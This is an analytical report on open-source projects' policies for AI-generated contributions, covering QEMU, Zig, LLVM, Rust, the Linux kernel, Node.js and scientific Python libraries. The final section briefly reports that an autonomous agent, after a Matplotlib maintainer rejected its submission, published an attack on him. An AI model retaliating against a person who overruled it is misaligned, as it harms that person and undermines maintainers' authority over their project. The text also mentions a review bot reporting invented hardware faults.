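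The most serious challenge comes from organisations that read the DCO differently. OpenInfra's *AI policy*, from the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software, welcomes AI-assisted work if an accountable person understands it and signs the DCO. The foundation encourages but doesn't require the use of models trained on compatibly licensed content. OpenInfra and the Linux kernel's developers both take the signature to mean that a person accepts responsibility for the contribution, which doesn't require a complete history of every line.

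Clause (b) supports the looser reading better than clause (a) does, so the reply does refute the claim that nobody can honestly sign for a model's output. But the output is still just as likely to contain copied code, and the contributor is responsible for something they have little means of checking. A project might reasonably refuse to put volunteers in that position.

### How QEMU relaxed its ban

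QEMU's policy always allowed for exceptions, which people could propose on the mailing list. In September 2025, Bonzini wrote in *docs/code-provenance* that contributors seeking one would explain what they wanted to use AI for and agree with the project on why they could credibly sign the DCO in that case. He acknowledged that an exception would not solve the copyright problem and that the project would only be adopting a position a reasonable contributor could hold. A proposal that month, QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, would have exempted changes with limited creative content, such as mechanical transformations. The page still listed no exceptions in August 2026.

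The pressure grew in May 2026. Tsirkin (2026), in *code-provenance*, suggested allowing AI-generated code whose creative part was clearly specific to QEMU and so came from the prompt. Peter Maydell, another maintainer, thought this was much too broad and wanted a discussion before anyone changed the text. Four days later Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, posted a narrower plan, based largely on a message by Kevin Wolf. It would have permitted:

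- mechanical changes, with a preference for fixed-rule tools where they can do the job;
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests;
- documentation and code comments, after strict fact-checking;
- tests, once the contributor had confirmed that they check the right thing.

Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Contributors would record their AI use in a commit trailer, "AI-used-for:", followed by a word such as "code" or "tests".

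Bonzini did not claim that the copying question was settled. He quoted Red Hat's concession that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored", and doubted that careful oversight was a practical remedy. But Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable, and projects that accepted AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble. He noted, though, that a community of individuals lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract from the work for a long time. A total ban had been easy to maintain while models rarely produced anything usable, but their improvement also made it harder to justify.

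His plan confined AI to places where copied material would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread. That is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it doesn't follow from the original argument that the code's origin cannot be certified. A contributor signs the same certificate for a test as for the core of the program, and the origin of a long test is no easier to trace. The exemptions for small fixes and mechanical changes fit the DCO reasoning reasonably well, because such changes contain little that anyone could own. The exemptions for tests and documentation make sense only if the project has decided to accept an occasional mistake.

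Maydell asked why an individual maintainer could waive a limit meant to contain the damage from tainted code. A maintainer might accept extra reviewing for herself, he said, but a copyright problem would affect everyone. Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could judge when code was so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. Bonzini gave an example he would not reject, in which a contributor writes the full specification and has a model fill in boilerplate that follows from it.

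They also argued over documentation, on grounds other than copyright. Maydell pointed out that code has to compile and pass tests, whereas only a human reader can catch an error in a manual. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and that intent is lost if a model writes the documentation from the code. He did not object to contributors using AI to correct their grammar or translate their own text, which Tsirkin valued for non-native English speakers.

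In December 2026 QEMU replaced the ban with new terms. Contributors may submit small pieces of AI-generated code if they label them with "AI-used-for:" and take responsibility for them, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). QEMU's developers cited the tools' recent progress, noting that a model reviewing a change can now propose a finished fix or write a test that shows whether a bug is real.

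The new rules are stricter about communication. Only people may file issues, submit patches or write to the mailing list, and they may not send maintainers model-written text. They can still use AI to correct their own writing and can quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. The developers could not agree on large AI-generated changes and postponed the decision.

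## Zig and LLVM: keeping reviewers' time for people who learn

QEMU relaxed its ban partly because models had improved. Zig, a programming language with a small core team, has a reason for its ban that would still apply if models wrote flawless code and the courts had settled every copyright question. The team reviews a newcomer's patch largely to help the newcomer develop as a contributor, and if a model wrote the patch, there may be nobody who learns from the review. Reviewers for LLVM and the Rust programming language share this concern, but both projects allow AI under certain conditions.

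### Zig's bet on the contributor

Zig's *Code of Conduct* has one of the strictest AI rules of any project. Contributors may not submit code or prose from a language model, or paraphrase its output. They may not use one to find bugs, translate a message or correct their spelling. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate. A comment that someone writes themselves is still unwelcome if a chatbot advised them on it, and nobody may discuss chatbots in the project's spaces. Andrew Kelley and Loris Cro, who are paid by the non-profit Zig Software Foundation, enforce the Code of Conduct.

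*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the ban. Maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to get a stranger's PR into shape. Zig's team helps newcomers finish imperfect work anyway, because most of a contributor's value to the project comes later. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". His examples of contributors who were worth the effort include Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig users set a program's icon on Windows, and Frank Denis, who worked on the standard library's cryptography.

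Reviewing a patch is worthwhile when v + pV > c, where c is the hours maintainers spend on the review, v is the hours the patch saves them, p is the chance that its author becomes a regular contributor, and V is the hours a regular saves them over time. If, to use invented numbers, c is 5, v is 2 and V is 200, the review takes three hours more than the patch saves, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 1.5%. Maintainers should then help a newcomer with a 3% chance of staying and turn away one with a 1% chance, even if their patches are identical. Better models may lower c, since correct code needs fewer rounds of review, but they also lower v, because a maintainer could get much the same patch by prompting a model herself.

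Cro defends the ban by arguing that AI users have been bad bets. Some sent PRs that wouldn't compile, and some opened with a change of 10,000 lines. Others sent code that looked fine and denied using a model, but their mistake-filled answers to follow-up questions showed otherwise. He accepts that these people misused the tool and that someone could in theory use AI and still be a valid contributor. But Zig already has more willing contributors than its reviewers can handle, so he thinks it irrational to bet on the riskier ones. *Zig President Says AI Coding Contributions Are ‘Invariably Garbage’* (2026) reports an interview in which Kelley said that AI contributions have negative value because they take up the team's review time.

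"Invariably" is hard to defend with the models of late 2026. Under a strict ban, careful AI users who read the rules also stay away or keep quiet, so the cases maintainers notice come disproportionately from careless people. Cro only has to show that AI users become regulars less often, but he gives no figures for that either. The extra PRs that Afroz and colleagues measured came mostly from repeat contributors, which doesn't suggest a wave of one-time contributors, though the study didn't identify who had used AI.

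Critics also objected that nobody can tell whether a model wrote a contribution. Cro replied that they had missed the point of the policy. His reply makes sense if the maintainers are judging a person over months, because someone who doesn't understand their own patches will probably struggle when reviewers ask about them. If a contributor hides their AI use but understands the work and keeps coming back, the reviewers' time was still well spent. An undetected violation therefore matters much less under Zig's reasoning than under NetBSD's, which is concerned with copied code going unnoticed.

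### Bun's faster compiler

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, maintains its own fork of the Zig compiler. In April 2026, its developers announced that they had made Bun compile four times faster, partly by having the compiler analyse the meaning of different pieces of code in parallel. They did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of its "strict ban on LLM-authored contributions" (Willison, 2026).

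Zig would have declined that patch even without the ban, according to a core contributor whose explanation Willison added in an update, so the patch is a less clear example of the ban's downside than it first seemed. Parallel analysis, which Zig had long planned, affects the language itself as well as the compiler. Zig doesn't take unsolicited proposals to change the language, so an outsider must first persuade a core team member to champion the idea.

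So Zig probably wouldn't have gotten this patch even without the ban. The ban may have prevented a conversation in which Bun's developers offered smaller pieces of the work or learned what Zig would accept. This case is a poor guide to how much Zig loses because of the ban overall, since Bun announced its decision publicly and most people who decide against sending a patch never mention it.

### The dispute at LLVM

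LLVM's earlier AI policy let contributors use models as an aid. In September 2025, Jon Chesterfield opened a forum thread called *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, arguing that the three no longer matched. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, he cited a pull request that had drawn attention on Hacker News. Its author had openly admitted using AI but hadn't disclosed it in the pull request itself.

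In *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities*, Savva (2026) analysed 195 replies in four LLVM threads on AI, including this one. The PR's author joined the thread, added a disclosure and defended the work, saying they had spent days reviewing and planning the code. They blamed its poor quality on having written it less than three months after graduating, with almost no compiler experience.

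This was awkward for the critics, because reviewers had always put up with weak first patches from inexperienced people. One participant asked whether LLVM should ban interns too. Another said that the aims of maintaining quality, sparing reviewers and welcoming newcomers were in conflict, and expected the project to compromise on the last by spending less effort on salvaging AI slop from new people.

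A participant in Chesterfield's thread accepted that working with newcomers loses time at first, but thought it vital because some of them eventually become maintainers. The same person doubted that LLVM had gained when an AI tool found something, even something nobody else had found, if the developers could have spent the time on something better.

Reviewers also needed a fair way to deal with people who kept sending poor work. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, efriedma-quic (2025) suggested letting the code of conduct committee impose temporary limits, such as one open PR at a time or no AI-generated bug reports. The committee had done this once before, after a user submitted a very large number of poor PRs. Breaking a limit would violate the code of conduct and could lead to a ban, but sending low-quality work would not itself be a violation,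 so newcomers wouldn't be accused of misconduct for lacking compiler skills. LLVM's current AI policy doesn't include this proposal.

Reid Kleckner, an LLVM maintainer, drafted the project's AI policy. An early draft limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. Several people wanted a complete ban, but Kleckner reported in *LLVM AI tool policy* that in a show of hands at an LLVM developer meeting, most of those present wanted to use AI to be more productive. An opponent replied there that LLVM had long discouraged bulk changes by any automatic tool without prior approval, and that being too permissive "betrays the duty of care we have to our users". LLVM's project council found broad support for Kleckner's final version and accepted it. DevClass reported the new rules in January 2026.

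### Extractive contributions

LLVM's policy allows contributors to use any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors have to read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. They label contributions that contain substantial generated content, for example with the commit trailer "Assisted-by:". The policy also bans agents that act without a person's approval, though the council has made an exception for a bot that maintains some build files.

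The central idea is the extractive contribution, Nadia Eghbal's term in *Working in Public* for a contribution that takes more work to review and merge than it is worth to the people who run the project. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. For a single patch that means v > c, but LLVM also encourages maintainers to spend time on newcomers who are willing to learn, so pV counts too. A patch can meet or fail this test whether a person or a model wrote it. One of the policy's examples of good practice is a PR with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves what a program does. The proof saves the reviewer much of the work of checking that the patch is correct.

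LLVM forbids all contributors, including experienced ones, from using AI to fix issues labeled "good first issue". These issues are rarely urgent, and the project leaves them open so that newcomers can get to know the code. An experienced developer could fix most of them quickly, so a newcomer who has a model fix one defeats most of the purpose of leaving it open.

When a submission fails the rule, the steps are as follows.

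1. The maintainer requests changes by pasting a standard reply. It tells the author that the PR doesn't appear to comply and needs more justification to be worth reviewing.
2. The author can make the change smaller or simpler, or show that it is more useful than it seemed.
3. If the PR is clearly going nowhere, maintainers add the label "extractive" so that other reviewers can put their time elsewhere.
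4. If the author still doesn't improve it enough, maintainers ask the moderators to lock the conversation.

The policy leaves the judgement to maintainers because nobody can weigh size, complexity and usefulness objectively, but this flexibility has drawbacks. An earlier draft had reviewers apply the label with the first reply. A participant in *LLVM AI tool policy* objected that this amounted to an accusation, which some reviewers would be more comfortable making than others. Savva quotes another participant who suspected that checking whether a PR met the standard often took nearly as long as a full review. After somebody merged a PR with undisclosed AI use, LLVM's developers argued publicly over whether it had broken the policy, and some found the wording on disclosure unclear.

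LLVM's developers are still revising the rules. In November 2026, Ramkumar Ramachandra proposed stronger wording on explainability and personal growth (Bradbury, 2026, *#673, November 23rd 2026*). Kleckner has since proposed limiting people without commit access to three PRs open for review at once (Bradbury, 2026, *#675, December 7th 2026*), which suggests that requiring people to understand their patches hasn't reduced the queue enough.

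### Rust gives reviewers the right to refuse

Under the Rust compiler team's *Proposal* to "empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs", a reviewer could turn down a PR without defending the decision at length. The warning signs included needlessly long descriptions, code unrelated to its stated purpose, and an author who misunderstood what the code did. Generative AI prompted the proposal, but the rule applied to everyone because people had also written such PRs without AI. LLVM lists the Rust draft among the influences on its own policy.

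Being able to refuse contributions did not solve the problem. Nelson (2026) recalls in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that enforcement was inconsistent and newcomers had no way of knowing the rules. Reviewers had been reluctant to close PRs because each represented somebody's hard work, and they had treated a polished PR as a sign that its author wanted to join and learn. With AI, a polished PR was no longer a reliable sign of hard work or of wanting to join and learn. By August 2026, Rust's main repository had 1,281 open PRs.

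That month, five Rust teams adopted a stricter policy written by Nelson, the *LLM Usage Policy*. Contributors can use a model to answer questions, check their work or suggest improvements, but generally not to create what they submit. They may submit AI-generated code only as an experiment, and only if a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it. The code must have thorough tests and be very unlikely to affect soundness, Rust's guarantee that ordinary code can't corrupt memory. If these PRs make up more than half of all those merged in six weeks, the project stops merging them for at least ten days.

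Nelson concedes that parts of the policy are unenforceable. Reviewers aren't expected to investigate whether contributors used AI, and only dishonesty about AI use violates the code of conduct. Offenders first get a warning, and repeat offenders may be banned. Rust thus answers the question LLVM left open by punishing dishonesty and closing PRs when the work is poor.

The teams will also use the experiment to find out whether AI users learn and contribute again, which would provide the evidence that Cro's argument lacks.

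### Why one project bans and the others set conditions

The investment argument supports a ban only if AI use predicts well enough that a contributor won't learn or stay. Cro thinks it does. Under Kleckner's policy, reviewers instead judge directly whether contributors understand their work, which is more accurate but takes some of the time the policy is supposed to save.

The difference has more to do with whom a ban would exclude. An oversupply of contributors can't explain it, because LLVM and Rust also have too many PRs. One participant in the LLVM discussion noted that a large share of contributors to projects of its size work for companies, and that most of those companies have adopted AI assistants. A ban would affect people whom LLVM has already trained and whose employers pay for their time. Cro expects to fill Zig's contributor places with newcomers who don't use AI.

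How each project makes decisions also affects its AI policy. Nelson writes that Rust has no leader who could impose a ban or declare AI a tool like any other. Some members object to AI on social and environmental grounds while others find it valuable, so the policy had to be tolerable to both sides. The few people who run Zig can act on a shared view.

Parts of Zig's ban also go beyond its stated rationale. Using a model to correct spelling doesn't prevent anyone from learning how a compiler works, and neither does talking about chatbots. A separate justification for a total ban is that it is simpler to explain and leaves less room for argument, which helps a small team.

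### Three contributors

| | Zig | LLVM | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular who uses AI | Not allowed | Allowed after self-review; label substantial use | Allowed if a reviewer agrees first |
| A newcomer who learns with AI | May not share AI output or ideas from it | Allowed, except on beginner tasks | May study a model's solutions, then write their own |
| A one-time author of a correct AI-written fix | Not allowed | Allowed if it is worth the review | Must find a willing reviewer first |

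The investment argument gives little reason to ban AI use by a regular contributor. The maintainers' investment in this person has already succeeded, and they know whether this person checks their work. A ban could drive the contributor away or slow them down. With AI, they may still understand less of what they submit, or send more than anyone can review, but LLVM's golden rule addresses both risks. The Rust Project said it rejected separate standards for project members partly because they would reinforce existing power structures. Yet under its policy, members decide for themselves whether a change is too critical for AI, while newcomers are warned to expect closer scrutiny.

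Newcomers are the hardest case, because AI can help them learn or let them skip learning. Rust's rule comes closest to the aim of keeping reviewers' time for people who learn. Newcomers can have a model generate several solutions, then study them and write their own from scratch. The Rust Project's *Writing code with LLMs* tells people to code easy issues themselves, without a model. LLVM's ban on AI for beginner tasks has the same purpose, but it is unclear whether asking a model to explain a function counts as using AI to fix the issue. Zig would lose someone like the recent graduate in LLVM's dispute, who answered the reviewers and took responsibility for the code. Another person whose replies appear in Savva's study would have trouble even under LLVM's rule. This person couldn't program, wanted to contribute with AI's help, and asked whether people like them were more of a burden than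 a benefit. Requiring contributors to understand their code excludes most such people, and a project that needs future reviewers has good reason to accept that.

A one-time author won't contribute again, so p is zero and only the patch counts. LLVM should take a small, correct fix that comes with a convincing test, and rejecting it would deprive users of a real benefit. Zig can reply that its reviewers are short of time, not patches, and that even good PRs have gone unreviewed for long periods. But the author could report the bug and let a maintainer fix it. A participant in the Ziggit forum's thread *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* concluded that this works better than a PR for a simple bug, because the team notices an issue sooner. Zig forbids such reports too if a model found the bug, whereas Rust accepts them from people who disclose the AI use and have verified the bug themselves.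 Maintainers can use a clear report of a real bug without investing in the person who sent it, so Cro's argument gives little support to this part of the ban.

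## The Linux kernel and Node.js: AI code under a named person's responsibility

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core program of every Linux system, needs a person who signs for it, understands it and answers for it. No kernel-wide rule bans AI-generated code or reserves tasks for people working without AI, though individual maintainers can be stricter. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, had a dispute in 2026 over whether this kind of personal responsibility is enough, even when the person signing is one of the project's leaders.

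### What the kernel requires

Contributors email their patches to mailing lists. The maintainer of the affected part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, passes accepted patches on until they reach Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over each release.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by:" trailer, because only a person can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Whoever submits the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it meets the kernel's licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the patch.

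Part of the page addresses AI tools directly. An assistant that someone uses to find and fix bugs has to follow a procedure, which includes these steps:

1. Read the whole process documentation, not just passages that turn up in a keyword search.
2. For any bug that isn't trivial, try to write a reproducer (a test that triggers the bug), and stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
3. Write a fix and check that it works. This is compulsory, on the grounds that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it.
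4. State plainly what it could not build, test or reproduce.
5. Leave the result for the person to review, and never send anything itself.

These steps shift work from the maintainer to the submitter, who has to supply a tested fix along with the complaint. They work only if the assistant reads the page and the user doesn't override it, but an assistant may follow instructions that its user has never seen.

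A companion page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, applies whenever any tool produced a meaningful part of a contribution. It exempts spelling corrections, name completion and reformatting. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts generated most of the code, they should include the prompts. This information belongs in the changelog (the explanation inside the commit message) or the cover letter (an email that introduces a set of patches).

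Maintainers have wide discretion over such a patch. They can treat it like any other, reject it outright, ask for extra tests or give it lower priority than work that people wrote. They can also question the contributor until they are satisfied that he or she understands the code, or suggest a better prompt instead of a specific correction. If the contributor can't defend the patch, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review, so a maintainer who suspects AI use doesn't have to prove it.

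### A commit message, line by line

The invented message below follows the format that the Linux kernel documentation gave in September 2026, shortly before the developers dropped the "Assisted-by:" trailer.

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `netcard: free the buffer when setup fails` | The part of the kernel and what the patch does |
| `The driver returns early if setup fails and never frees its buffer. Free it first.` | The changelog: the problem and the solution |
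| `Fixes: 3f9a1c27be04 ("netcard: add a receive buffer")` | The earlier commit that introduced the bug |
| `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle` | A language model helped, and so did Coccinelle, a tool that finds and rewrites patterns in code |
| `Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>` | The author certifies the DCO |
| `Reviewed-by: Tom Berg <tom@example.org>` | Another developer has reviewed the patch |
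| `Signed-off-by: Mei Lin <mei@example.org>` | The maintainer who accepted the patch certifies it in turn |

The sign-offs show the patch's route towards Torvalds, and the first one normally identifies the main author. Until the summer of 2026, the fourth line would also have named the model. Today Ruiz would leave that line out and explain her use of AI in the changelog or cover letter.

### From an undisclosed patch to a disclosure rule

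At a conference in June 2025, Sasha Levin, a long-standing kernel developer, described a patch whose code and changelog a model had written for him. He had reviewed and tested the patch, and it was already part of Linux 6.15, but the maintainer who accepted it had not known that a model wrote it. By checking the code and signing off on it, Levin had done most of what the kernel project now asks of contributors, but the reviewers could not decide whether to review it differently.

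The following month David Alan Gilbert proposed a trailer for disclosing tools, with wording that took no position on whether using them was a good idea. Levin first tried disclosing a model with the trailer "Co-developed-by:". LWN reported that David Hildenbrand, another developer, thought a new trailer such as "Assisted-by:" would fit better. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested the same.

The Maintainers Summit, a yearly invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers, discussed the question in Tokyo later in 2025. Attendees agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. His text shipped with Linux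 7.0.

In January 2026, while the developers were still discussing the text, Lorenzo Stoakes wanted it to address AI slop, but Torvalds refused. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he argued that documentation would never solve the problem because people who send slop don't label it, and he wanted the guidance to treat AI as a tool and stay out of the wider fight. His prediction about labels held up well. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, later added the requirement to the main guide for submitters, hoping a few more of them would see it.

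### Removing the model names

The first version of the trailer included the name of the AI tool and the exact model. In March 2026, a developer posted results from a search of the code awaiting the next release in a thread about the kernel's patch-checking script. The entries included "Claude:claude-opus-4-6", "unnamed:deepseek-v3.2" and "gkh_clanker_2000".

On 1 July, kernel maintainer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* to shorten the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". He complained that the project's history had become like "a free advertising platform for a bunch of AI companies" and asked what anyone gained from the detail. He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule. One participant agreed about the advertising and had already set up a script to strip the trailers from networking patches.

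Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, didn't care what the trailer contained as long as it stayed, because he used it as a signal to evaluate a patch differently. He saw no harm in naming models, and wrote that some people wanted to show off their model while some companies refused to let theirs appear. Corbet circulated Brauner's change again on 22 July, but was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy (Corbet, 2026). The change was in the documentation by September.

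Without the names, reviewers could no longer tell whether a patch came from a strong model or a weak one, which matters when models improve as fast as they did between 2025 and 2026. They also could not search the history for patches from a particular model if it later turned out to copy code or repeat a certain mistake. But the record had always been too incomplete for either purpose. Corbet counted 706 commits with the trailer in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and some of the entries hid the tool's name.

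Reviewers found it more useful to know how a contributor had used a model. Hildenbrand wrote that he couldn't tell this from the trailer, and that he could learn nothing from its absence. In reply to Corbet's patch, Ryabitsev showed a format he had tried himself, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer can then see that the model chose the design as well as writing the code, and can question the author about the design first. Ryabitsev did not press for this format, and the kernel never added the bracketed list to its own.

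### Why the kernel dropped the trailer

At the next summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, the developers agreed to drop "Assisted-by:". Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove it the next day. Of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version, 1,884 carried the trailer, about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. His guess is about people rather than changes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but nobody at the summit seems to have thought that 10% was close to the true share of AI-assisted changes.

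Who complied was a stronger reason for giving up on the rule than how few did, because compliance had roughly doubled since the summer and the project could have waited longer. The participant who stripped the trailers had pointed out that reviewers most need to know about inexperienced people who trust a model's output, and that these people tend not to add the trailer, out of shame or because they want full credit. If so, the trailer mostly marked careful people's patches. Another developer added that anyone could deny using AI, so the rule penalised those who were honest. Corbet had argued since July that the project should enforce the rule or drop it.

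Opinions at the summit differed. According to Linux Stans, Shuah Khan still found the trailer useful, while Torvalds worried that a compulsory label might scare people away from the tools. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by:" trailer. Arnd Bergmann said this would help him decide whom to spend time helping, which is similar to Zig's reason for its ban. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and now supported removal.

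Laurent Pinchart objected on the mailing list that the kernel still needed to set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied on 13 October that by this logic Pinchart should give up compilers and write his patches in assembly language, to prove that he understood what the computer was doing. He wrote that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against particular tools and that he expected people to understand their work.

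The comparison between AI models and compilers is less convincing than it sounds. A compiler translates a program by fixed rules that thousands of people have tested, so a programmer rarely needs to read what it produces, whereas a model's output needs checking every time. Someone can also submit that output without understanding either the problem or the code. Pinchart had asked for stated expectations rather than a ban. In practice the two men disagreed only slightly, because contributors are still expected to be open about their tools under the guidelines on tool-generated content. Headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) were therefore exaggerated.

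The permanent record did change. The summit suggested putting the information in the cover letter, which reviewers read but which doesn't become part of the commit. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will be able to tell whether a later defect came from generated code, or which parts a person wrote and can hold copyright in. Both are real losses in principle, but perhaps most AI-assisted patches carried no label even before the change, so a search of the history would already have given misleading answers.

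### Node.js: a change from inside the trusted group

The worry in the kernel's debate was mostly about strangers, but Matteo Collina belongs to Node.js's technical steering committee, which makes the project's main technical decisions. Over Christmas 2025 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on disk. This is useful for packing an application into a single file and for tests that shouldn't touch the real disk. The PR he submitted on 22 January 2026 had about 19,000 lines of code across some 100 files, according to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026).

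On 18 March Fedor Indutny, a former member of the same committee, published a petition against AI-generated code in Node.js core. More than 80 developers signed it by name and another 58 anonymously, according to Node.js Tech Stack. Andrew Kelley, Zig's president, was among the signers.

Collina met every condition the kernel sets. On his blog, Adventures in Nodeland, he writes that he was open about using Claude Code from the start and that people remain responsible for what they submit. According to heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, he concentrated on the architecture, interface design and review, and left the tedious writing to the model, including tests, documentation and the many variants of each function. This is roughly where a model saves the most effort, because Node.js offers most file operations in three forms, so much of the code repeats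 a pattern that already exists elsewhere in the project.

The petition *No AI code in Node.js Core* warns that a lower standard for accepted code could weaken contributors' grasp of the core and threaten the project's long-term survival, because open-source projects often have to train new people. Collina's knowledge of the design addresses this concern only while he stays. If he left, his successors would inherit thousands of lines that nobody had worked out by hand. Maintainers face the same problem with code written by a colleague who has left, though, and good tests and documentation help in both cases. The petition gives no evidence that generated code is harder to take over.

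Its other argument is that good models require a paid subscription or expensive hardware, and the signers want reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying. This demand is odd, since a model may give different code for the same prompt and reviewers can judge the submitted code directly. The worry about cost is more reasonable. LPAR quotes LWN's report that Torvalds ends each session with an AI clean-up pass lasting a couple of hours, which is more than a free service allows. If maintaining the code comes to depend on such passes, volunteers without a subscription will be at a disadvantage.

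Many people outside the project were more concerned about the size of the change than about the use of AI. Node Weekly (2026) found that Reddit commenters largely supported AI but opposed PRs of more than 10,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, one person would need about 63 hours to read Collina's PR. A handwritten PR of that length would raise the same objection, but hardly anyone could write one over a holiday.

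On the legal question, Collina cites Red Hat's lawyers and the OpenJS Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Node.js. By his account, they largely agreed with the kernel's developers that AI may help as long as a person takes responsibility. This is the looser reading of the DCO, and it doesn't settle whether a model has copied someone's code. The petition's arguments about training and cost don't depend on the DCO, so even a sound legal opinion on it would not have ended the dispute.

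InfoQ still described the file system as a proposal in May 2026, two months after the petition. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on a ban.

### What responsibility can and cannot do

A signature identifies the person to ask when something breaks. Without one, a contributor could blame the model, and maintainers would have nobody to question about the design. The signature carries little legal weight for users, since open-source licences generally disclaim liability for defects, so the main penalty for the signer is loss of trust. That matters a great deal to someone like Collina, who has years of standing in his project, but very little to a stranger who sends one patch under a new name. Holding signers responsible therefore works best with contributors whom maintainers already know and least need to worry about.

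A sign-off also doesn't prove that the signer understood the code. The day he answered Pinchart, Torvalds submitted ten patches for a long-standing slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Slashdot reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

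Race conditions are common in handwritten kernel code, and several developers had tried to fix this slowdown over the years without finding an ideal solution. So the episode is poor evidence against the model, but it shows that a signature from perhaps the most experienced person in the project could not replace other people's review.

The kernel is short of review time. In August, Torvalds called a large number of late fixes the new normal and attributed many of them to AI tools that review code, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. Each of those fixes has a human signer but still needs someone else to review it.

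The kernel's developers are trying to use AI to add review capacity. A bot called Sashiko now reviews patches on many of the mailing lists. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that there is a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's language models, and that developers run several models on each patch to weed out invented problems, though some still get through. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, credits Sashiko with finding real bugs, but says that on difficult parts of the kernel it has also reported errors based on processor features that don't exist. He argues that such a report is worse than a missed bug, because it is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. No contributor has taken responsibility for the bot's report, so the maintainer has no author to question about it.

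## Scientific Python libraries: conditions on AI use, and the problem of autonomous agents

Like the Linux kernel, the main scientific Python libraries require a person to take responsibility for AI-assisted code. Their rules are stricter than the kernel's on disclosure and on using a model to write to maintainers, and they bar autonomous agents from submitting work. In February 2026, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib rejected a submission from one of these agents, and the agent published an attack on him.

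Scientists often use several of these libraries in one program. NumPy handles arrays of numbers, SciPy adds numerical methods such as optimisation, and SymPy does algebra with symbols. scikit-learn provides machine learning, and MNE-Python analyses recordings of brain activity. The libraries share some developers and a forum, so an argument about AI in one project soon spreads to the others.

### The current rules

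The table compares SymPy's policy with SciPy's *AI Policy*, NumPy's *AI Policy*, scikit-learn's *Contributing*, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* and MNE-Python's contributing page. SymPy's disclosure rule is in its PR template, which a developer quoted on the project's mailing list in *PR descriptions being deleted*.

| Library | AI-generated code | Written communication | Disclosure | Explanation by the author | Penalty |
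|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Allowed; the contributor is responsible | Must come from a person | Tool and generated lines; minor help exempt | Required | Maintainers can reject the PR |
| SciPy | Allowed if it meets the project's standards | No AI, except for translation and grammar | Tools, how they were used, and which parts are generated | Required, including for related existing code | Rejection |
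| NumPy | As SciPy | As SciPy; explicitly covers comments and descriptions | As SciPy | As SciPy | Rejection |
| scikit-learn | Allowed after personal review and testing | No pasted AI text; help with grammar or English allowed | Required | On request | Closure without review; blocks for automated accounts |
| Matplotlib | Not for problems the contributor couldn't solve alone, nor for beginner issues | Translation and proofreading only, close to the original wording | Whether and how | Must fully understand the output | Rejection; possible ban or report to GitHub |
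| MNE-Python | As scikit-learn, with a check for copied algorithms | No pasted AI text | Tools, manner and scope | On request | As scikit-learn |

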